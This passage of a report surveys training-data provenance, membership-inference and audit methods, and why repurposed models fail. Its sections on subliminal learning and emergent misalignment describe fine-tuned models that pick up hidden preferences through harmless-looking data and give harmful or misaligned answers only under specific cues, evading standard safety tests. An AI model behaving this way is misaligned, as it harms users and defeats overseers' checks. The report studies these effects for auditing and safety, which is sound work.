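A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a provider has broken the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues also take marks off for leaving the form's optional fields blank. A summary can also get a high grade without being informative about the data. Bria AI received an A for usefulness, though it trained its image model only on licensed data, which it barely had to describe.

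Hardly anyone checks whether these records are true. Whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face writes its card. Gebru and colleagues didn't intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, and Blankvoort and colleagues graded what providers wrote without examining the training data. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it won't check whether particular works were in the training data, so that is left to outside auditors and people who suspect a developer used their material.

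Adapted models add another difficulty. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a large developer's model to summarise documents, and a hospital in Utrecht wants to use it for discharge letters. If the firm has changed the model enough to count as its provider, it must publish a summary of only the data it added, with a link to the original developer's summary if there is one. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs, and may leave gaps if they explain them. The hospital will probably find a sentence on the model card about summarising documents, but it is much less likely to find out whether anyone has tried the model on Dutch medical notes, so it would have to test the model on its own letters.

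## Can an outsider find out where training data came from?

The hospital in Utrecht could rely only on the developers' own records, and such records are often missing and rarely checked. An outsider can sometimes learn more by tracing a dataset back through published documents, finding the models and programs that use it, or testing a finished model for signs that it was trained on particular texts. A regulator or hired auditor may also be able to inspect the training run.

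### Tracing datasets through documents

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, for example to teach language models to follow instructions. The team, which included lawyers, looked for each dataset's licence, the terms on which its creators let others use it. They compared what GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed with what the creators had written, and accepted a licence only if the creators had applied it to the data and not just to the accompanying software. Volunteers also went through about 500 academic papers by hand to find out where the text had first appeared.

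The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the manual search cut that to about 30%. The licences they did list were often wrong. Hugging Face described 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the team found that the creators of 122 of them had allowed only non-commercial or academic use, and it could find no licence for another 164. Contributors had often copied the software's licence by mistake. The figure of 122 depends partly on the team's decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid people to build competing models from its output, as a non-commercial licence. The paper also reports that the sites' terms were too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, but that range includes blank entries for datasets whose creators had restricted their use.

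Information about the original sources tends to get lost when people repackage datasets. People who build large collections usually cite the paper behind each smaller dataset but don't list the websites its data came from. Volunteers traced 14.6% of the datasets to Wikipedia and 6.2% to Reddit, but 7% came from web pages that the datasets' creators hadn't disclosed.

The audit records who made a dataset, where the text came from, its languages, topics and tasks, and its licence. Like the EU's form for training summaries, it has no entry for why anyone wrote the text. The licence is a poor guide to this, because it covers only what the dataset's creator permits. Mahari and colleagues note that dataset creators often only collect text that other people wrote, yet generally assume they own the result.

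The entries on language and source are more useful than the licence for predicting failures. Even when a dataset covered a language of Africa, Asia or South America, the text almost always came from North American or European creators and websites, though the team found this hard to measure. A developer who sees only the label "Swahili" might expect a model trained on such data to understand a farmer in Tanzania, but seeing the source as well would give them a reason to test the model in Tanzania first.

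### Following restrictions downstream

A licence is easier to trace than a purpose because most hosting sites have a separate field for it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models, then checked that each program ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This linked about 136,000 software projects to nearly 7,000 models.

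Licence restrictions were rarely carried over from datasets to models or from models to software. Only 20.7% of links from a non-commercial dataset led to a model with a non-commercial licence. Some models have AI-specific licences that prohibit certain uses, and just 0.4% of the projects using those models kept such a licence. Most of the software came with a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything as long as they credit the author.

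The number of these changes that break the rules depends heavily on which rules the researcher applies. Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against their own compatibility rules and two older sets.

| Link | Conflicts under Jewitt and colleagues' rules | Under an earlier study's rules | Under the EU's licensing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
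| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The older rules don't cover licences written for AI. Under the new ones, an application must include the terms of any model it uses that has such a licence, even if its own code is licensed differently. This requirement accounts for most of the 35.5%. It is debatable, because a programmer who releases a photo-sorting app under a permissive licence may mean to license only her own code, and if the app downloads the model from Hugging Face, the model's original terms may still apply. Even so, her users won't learn of the model's restrictions unless they look it up themselves.

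Restrictions also change when people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* arranges models on Hugging Face into family trees, using the parent model that each developer declared. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 links between parent and child, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include its terms, yet when developers changed it, they most often chose one of two permissive licences that lack those terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of adaptation from the original.

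These findings cover licences, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that stated purposes get lost in the same way. Licences are standard labels and their owners can sue, whereas a purpose is usually a sentence in a model card that nobody has to repeat. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". If the parent's card warned that nobody had tried the model on medical text, the warning would probably not reach the hospital. The comparison with licences is imperfect, because a developer may deliberately drop a licence term to be free to sell the model, but has less to gain by dropping a note about purpose.

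The closest thing to direct evidence is the task label, such as "translation" or "text classification", which changed in 23% of the links. But the label is a technical category, so a model for summarising news could become one for summarising discharge letters without a change of label. A changed label might also only correct an old mistake.

### Testing the model for a particular text

Someone who suspects that a developer used her writing can also test the model, without relying on documents. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the words in the training text. Membership inference uses this to judge whether a text was in the training data. The tester calculates the probability the model gives the text, often compares it with the result from a similar model, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

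Suppose the beekeeping forum has 100,000 posts and a developer trained on 200 of them. A test flags 3.8% of the posts that the developer used and 1% of those it didn't, so it will flag about 8 of the 200 and 998 of the other 99,800. If the beekeeper's post is flagged, the chance that the developer used it is under 1%. If the developer had used half the forum, the same test would flag 1,900 used posts and 500 unused ones, and that chance would be 79%. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the forum the developer used.

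*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training procedure. The researchers repeated a late stage of the model's training. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents similar in subject, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared their model with the institute's own, which had been trained on the same data except for the passages they had replaced. In 85.4% of the main group of pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner. Yet with the false positive rate held at 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. An outsider would do worse, because nobody outside the experiment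 has such a closely matched model for comparison.

Other recent work also shows modest results. Researchers often report the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 50% is no better than guessing. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 methods on several sizes of OLMo 2, and the best averaged 68%. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that requires training many comparison models. The method worked on models of up to a billion parameters but scored below 70% in practical settings.

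Many earlier tests made the methods look better because of how researchers chose the texts. If the training texts date from before 2017 and the others from after 2023, a program can separate them by the events they mention, without using the model. When Shi and colleagues deliberately let the two groups differ, the methods' scores changed by up to 42 percentage points.

Similar texts in the training data can also mislead the test. Banaei and colleagues inserted many scientific papers into the training data, and the model then gave higher probabilities to held-back papers from the same website. This gain was nearly twice as large as the additional gain from inserting a paper itself. A beekeeper whose post scores highly may therefore have learned only that the developer used other posts about bee stings.

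The test does better with repeated texts and with some short ones. It caught about 79% of papers that the team had inserted eight times, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. It caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, when the team set a separate threshold for that source. It also works far better on collections than on single documents. With thirteen matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that training had included the inserted half, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

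### From suspicion to proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests can't convince a judge that a model trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show how often the test gives an equally strong result for a model that didn't train on the text. That requires the same model trained without the text, which an outsider can't build without knowing the rest of the training data.

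Accusers have tried several substitutes. They can compare the text with later writing, but that differs in subject and style. They can limit the comparison to texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data, but this excludes almost all older texts, and the stated date may be wrong. An author can also compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have published a book about Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many reviews, fan stories and encyclopaedia articles mention him.

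Some researchers accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a particular text. An accuser can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. A publisher can mark its text before releasing it, by subtly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Or the publisher can plant a random code, called a canary, and later check how highly the model ranks that code among all the codes the publisher might have chosen.

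Suppose a publisher picks one of *N* possible codes at random and hides it in an article as a canary. If the code influenced nothing else in the training data, a model that never saw the article has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking it among its top *k*, because only *k* codes can be in the top *k* and the publisher was equally likely to pick any code. With 1,000 possible codes, a test that checks whether the right one is in the top ten therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

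Marks and canaries don't help the beekeeper, who posted years ago without either. Marked text also has to make up enough of the training data to be detected. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73.4% with 1% false positives in a model with seven billion parameters, but at an injection rate of 10%. Few websites supply close to a tenth of a large model's training data.

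Some researchers think that testing whole collections of texts gets around the objection. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates sets of texts together and limits the rate of false identifications. The results on matched pairs partly support this approach, but Banaei and colleagues warn that the effect of similar texts doesn't average out as the collection grows. The accuser still needs comparable texts that the developer certainly didn't use, and preferably a closely related model, so Zhang and colleagues' argument holds for closed commercial models. An accused developer could also have paraphrased the text before training, a problem that *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) raises.

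Even a perfect test would show only that a text was in the training data. A person testing their own writing may also know why they wrote it. The beekeeper, for example, could compare her purpose in writing her post with the developer's, which no document audit can do for her. But the test works worst on single posts.

Membership inference could also help the hospital predict a failure. Suppose the hospital chooses a model for its high score on a published set of medical questions. If the developer trained the model on those questions, the score overstates how well it will do on new ones, and large developers don't disclose this overlap. The hospital could test the whole set at once, which is easier than testing a single question, but it would still need similar questions that the developer had never seen.

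### Inspecting the training run

An auditor with the developer's cooperation can check much more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer hand over a "training transcript". This contains the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor then checks whether these materials fit together, in several ways:

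- A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen better than other data. Each checkpoint should therefore show the strongest trace of the data that came immediately before it, and an invented checkpoint won't.
- The developer must derive the model's starting point and the order of its data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily construct a false dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
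- If the model changes unusually sharply between two checkpoints, the auditor repeats that stretch of training and compares the result.

Not counting the repeated stretches of training, these checks use about 1.3% of the computing power of the original training. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in a single stretch. The first check missed it, but the model changed suspiciously between checkpoints, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

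The method fails when a developer hides a modest amount of data in a few stretches of training. Choi and colleagues say it therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. If a developer slipped the water company's call transcripts into a dataset of billions of words, the auditor would probably miss them. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. And the auditor needs confidential data, the model itself and hardware able to repeat parts of the training. An outsider can get these only with the developer's consent or a legal power to demand them.

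A verified transcript would give an auditor a complete list of the data, but not the reason anyone collected them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to checking purpose. The developer commits in advance to a list of sources and rules for which records are eligible, then produces a cryptographic proof that every training step used only eligible records. The paper doesn't cover consent forms, but a rule could admit only those DNA records in Leeds whose consent code covers the project. The proof would confirm that the developer had applied the rule, but not that the curator had coded the forms correctly. Cryptographic fingerprints also match only exact copies, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out, so correcting one spelling in a record would make it count as a different record.

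### Data that look harmless

Even inspecting every record may not be enough if another model wrote them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises their main experiment, in which they instructed one language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference. Filtering out every explicit reference to owls didn't prevent this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

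The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much more often the second model named the target animal, using small open models. Among runs where it did so more often than any control model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when the two models shared a base model, and 0.8 points when their base models had different starting points and had seen their data in a different order. Part of the effect came from how often each number appeared in the sequences. When the researchers replaced the sequences with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

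Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Two of the 2026 papers tie it to low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues also found it when they retrained all of a small model, which counts against that view, at least for models of that size. Detection is improving. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites methods that pick out the suspicious part of an otherwise harmless dataset. These methods use models to analyse the data, but a person reading the numbers would notice nothing.

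Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chatbot to steer customers towards its own policies and also uses it to write arithmetic exercises. A school publisher then trains a maths tutor on the exercises, starting from the same base model. A reviewer would find correct sums and a permissive licence, and purpose limitation wouldn't apply because the exercises contain no personal data. Whether the tutor would learn to promote the insurer's policies is unknown, because most experiments on this kind of transfer used simple preferences such as favourite animals. The publisher's only warning would be a record of which model wrote the exercises and what the insurer had trained it to do.

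## Why do models fail when they are moved to a new purpose?

Researchers have explained several failures of repurposed models, and four causes stand out. The training data may describe people or conditions unlike those in the new setting. The label (the answer the developer trained the model to give) may not measure what the new users need to know. The same errors may do more harm in the new setting. Fine-tuning the model for a new task may also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

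### Children's X-rays as a comparison group

In 2020, research teams around the world tried to train models to recognise Covid-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans. They needed images of people with and without the disease, and many teams downloaded collections that other researchers had published for other purposes.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from 1 January to 3 October of that year and kept 319 after screening titles, abstracts and full texts. Of these, 61 described their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the models in those 61 papers was fit for clinical use.

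Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same set of pneumonia X-rays as a comparison group. The patients in it were children aged one to five, which the papers commonly did not mention. Suppose a team trains a model on 500 X-rays of adults with Covid and 500 of small children with pneumonia. The model can classify them all correctly by ribcage size, and it will do just as well on new images from the same two sources. On a ward of adults, it will classify every patient as having Covid because they all have adult-sized ribcages.

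Images from other hospitals might have exposed the problem, but 47 of the 61 papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Another team believed it had tested its model on outside images, but that collection contained its training images. Collections of X-rays had been copied, merged and renamed so often that developers lost track of what was in them. Many authors cited the children's dataset under the wrong name, because they had found a copy on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Of the 37 papers that used deep learning, the method behind most current AI, 26 didn't report the demographics of their training and test groups.

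Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It can be much harder to spot than the difference between a toddler and an adult. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) of 92% to almost 100%.

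DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what models that detect Covid in X-rays rely on. They built one as recent papers had, from 408 Covid X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from a single US hospital. The model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to predict Covid. It did well on unseen images from the same collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

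The researchers then mapped which parts of an image most affected the answer. The lungs sometimes mattered, but so did the position of the shoulders and the small markers that label the body's left or right side. When they swapped these markers between a Covid X-ray and a non-Covid one, the model's odds of Covid for the patient without Covid rose about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Clues like the markers and shoulder position are called shortcuts because they let a model get the right answer in training without recognising the disease.

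Testing a model at another hospital is the usual safeguard, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places. If more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, a model that can tell a man's chest X-ray from a woman's will do better than chance at each. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections. A model trained only on images from around Valencia also did badly on outside images, although they had expected it to learn fewer shortcuts.

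Researchers have since tried to clean up the data. Roberts and colleagues advised developers to match the ages and other characteristics of the groups they compare, and to run their models on X-rays from before the pandemic, which cannot show Covid. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular shortcuts. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between the Covid and non-Covid images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts the researchers didn't search for. One of them was the source of the Covid images in DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large X-ray collections and flags images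 for a person to review before anyone trains a model on them.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these software products, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The paper didn't name the product, but Morse identified the company behind it in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*.

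Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software produces its results, but this team had the program's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with data on the patients' later health. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces the study's central pages. The data included 100,009 yearly risk scores. The program used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the total cost of that patient's care in the next year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

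Cost was a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Insurers record the cost of care in order to pay for it, while no single field in a patient's file shows how much help the patient needs. Cost usually rises with need, since sicker people tend to get more care. But American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The gap averaged $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

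Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same four chronic illnesses, and the White patient's care costs $8,000 a year. If the average gap applies, the Black patient's care costs about $6,200. A program that predicts cost accurately will give the Black patient a lower score, and he would have to become sicker to get the same score.

A check of the program against its own target, cost, would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this made no difference because the bias was in the label. It showed up only when the researchers compared scores with signs of illness such as blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of chronic conditions. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*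 reports that, among patients the program rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on who got help. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

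The researchers then retrained the program with a new label, a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than White ones, Becker's Hospital Review reported. An 84% reduction would leave about 7,800.

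Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. This is a fair point about patients between the two thresholds, whose doctors could overrule the score. But it doesn't apply to sick patients who scored below the 55th percentile, because the program never prompted their doctors to consider them.

An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year needs a forecast of costs, and the program's forecast would have worked well for that. The same forecast misled hospitals that used it to find the sickest patients. The seed company made a similar mistake when it relied on labels about potato skins to find viruses.

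### Invented sentences in medical notes

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Software companies have built tools on it that transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, although OpenAI advises against using it in high-risk settings. These tools use Whisper for its original task, turning speech into text, but a mistake in a clinic can do much more damage.

The mistakes can also be hard to see. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up an association between people. *Reducing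 Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

We can roughly estimate the harm by multiplying four numbers: how many clips Whisper transcribes, how often it invents text, how often nobody notices, and how much damage each unnoticed invention does. Suppose a cookery channel and a medical practice each transcribe 500 clips, and Whisper invents text in 1% of them, so each ends up with five false passages. A viewer who reads "add two onions" while the cook holds up a leek will know the caption is wrong. A doctor who signs the day's notes that evening may not remember whether a patient mentioned an allergy to penicillin, and the invented sentence will be as grammatical as the rest. The error rate is the same in both places, but an error in the clinic is more likely to go unnoticed, and an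 unnoticed error there does more harm.

The 1% figure comes from research interviews, many of them with people who have trouble speaking, so the true rate in a clinic could be higher or lower. The link with pauses is concerning because a doctor may be silent for a minute while listening to a patient's chest.

Newer studies have tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech, so any text it produces is invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text for 121,378 of 301,317 such recordings, or 40.3%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.88% for one of the larger versions of the model and 72.63% for a small one. The studies' results may differ partly because they used different recordings, since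 the rate varies with recording length. None of these rates is an error rate for ordinary conversation, but they suggest that silence and background noise are a serious weakness.

Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases, such as repeated acknowledgments, applause markers and lines that look like subtitles. The 2025 study listed the most common ones so that software can delete them. A list can't catch an invented allergy, though, because nobody has seen that exact sentence before.

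Other repairs change the model. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running, which cut the rate of invented text on speechless audio to 27.33% for the larger version and 14.11% for the small one, with a slight loss of accuracy on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues analysed, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Deleting any word fragment shorter than a twentieth of a second removed the repetitions.

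These repairs don't reach every model that depends on Whisper. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, so fabricated text may have entered their training data. Someone choosing Kotoba-Whisper for a clinic in Osaka would need to know the source of its training transcripts to suspect that it might have the same fault.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. In the training examples, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

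A company could have a good reason to train a model that is unsuitable as a general assistant. For example, a security firm might need thousands of flawed programs to test a tool for finding flaws, so it fine-tunes a model to write them, and the model does this well. A year later, somebody connects the model to the firm's customer help page because it is already running and answers questions fluently. Testing the code it writes would not reveal that it might tell a customer to stop taking his heart medicine.

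Later experiments showed that insecure code isn't the only cause. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work in which researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, even when the fine-tuning added only a very small component to the model.

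Mixing good examples into bad training data can leave a model misaligned in ways that ordinary questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

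In a second experiment, the researchers wrote recipes for thousands of dishes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and in no others. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

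Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, as a developer might after discovering the problem. After as many as 10,000 harmless examples, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. A buyer who asked only the standard questions would conclude that the model was safe. To find the fault, the buyer would have to know that the training data contained code, or fish, and test the model on that subject.

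The purpose stated in the training examples also affected when a model misbehaved, but it did not remove the problem. In the 2025 study, a model trained on similar code showed no emergent misalignment when the user in the examples explained that the code was for educational purposes. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training, but mainly when the new question also contained educational cues.

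These experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and they used data chosen to be harmful. Most companies fine-tune models on ordinary letters and reports, but bad examples can get into a large dataset by accident and be mixed with good ones, as the 2026 experiments imitate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict its answer afterwards, which may give some warning.

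### The same purpose at a different hospital

A model can also fail without any change of purpose. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software manages patient records for many hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals used it as Epic intended, to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis.

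In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 63%, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

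Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had labelled cases of sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, but hospitals bill for it differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. When the Michigan team excluded scores from after staff had intervened, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which he thought was of little use to a doctor, rather than to its calculations.

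Outside tests of the first model have produced AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

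Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital system can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had fine-tuned it this way. The new version's AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, and it outperformed the old one at every site. Most alerts were still false: with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

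The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, even though both used the same product for the same purpose.

The results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place. Recorded sepsis did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

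Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the new version on about 250,000 past visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and ran it in the background on 198,494 later ones. They trained it to predict sepsis as clinical researchers usually define it, and also checked its predictions against two other official definitions.

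| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share of visits | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in training) | Clinical research | 2.9% | 89% | 24% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 94% | 16% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 85% | 11% |

Average precision, which is roughly the share of alerts that are correct averaged over all possible thresholds, fell on both definitions the model hadn't been trained on. Part of the fall only reflects how rare each kind of sepsis is, since random guessing would score 1.2% on SEP-1 and 2.0% on the Adult Sepsis Event. Compared with guessing, the model did about 13 times better on SEP-1, eight times better on the definition it was trained for, and less than six times better on the Adult Sepsis Event. A hospital could therefore get good results using the model to help its doctors, then be disappointed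 when it used the same scores to estimate how many sepsis cases to report to public health officials.

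## Would a purpose check have caught these failures?

Developers could run three checks before relying on a model for a new purpose. They could apply the GDPR's compatibility test, read a written record of what the data were for, or test the model on people like those it will serve. The table applies these checks to six failures. A check that flagged every change of purpose would catch every failure that followed such a change, so the table also includes four projects in which the purpose changed, or may have, and nobody has shown that the result failed.

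The four cases are Epic's second sepsis model, the NHS model Foresight, Streams, the kidney alert app that DeepMind tested at the Royal Free, and a model that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have Covid. According to *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, the X-ray model's developers used images from a Minnesota hospital group and from public collections, one of which dates from 2013, before Covid existed. The model did well on later patients and on images from other hospitals, and the researchers then followed its use in 12 US hospitals.

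F marks a fact and J a judgement. In the third column, "data" means somebody used the data for a new purpose, and "model" means somebody used the finished model for one. For projects outside the GDPR's reach, the fourth column is based on the hypothetical case of somebody in the EU doing the same thing today.

| Case | Did data protection law apply? | Did the purpose change? | Would Article 6(4) require a test? | Would a record of purpose, population and label show the mismatch? | What exposed it? |
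|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | | | | | |
| Children's X-rays in Covid models | Unclear: coded patient numbers (J) | Data: yes (F) | No: research presumption (J) | Yes: the ages (J) | Reviewers reading 61 papers (F) |
| Covid X-rays from journals and websites, the rest from one hospital | Unclear: published images (J) | Data: yes (J) | No: research presumption (J) | Partly: the separate sources, not the shortcuts (J) | Tests on Spanish X-rays (F) |
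| Cost forecast used to choose patients for extra help | Not the GDPR: US patients (F) | Data: yes (F) | Yes, with a probable pass (J) | Yes: the label (J) | Comparing scores with patients' health (F) |
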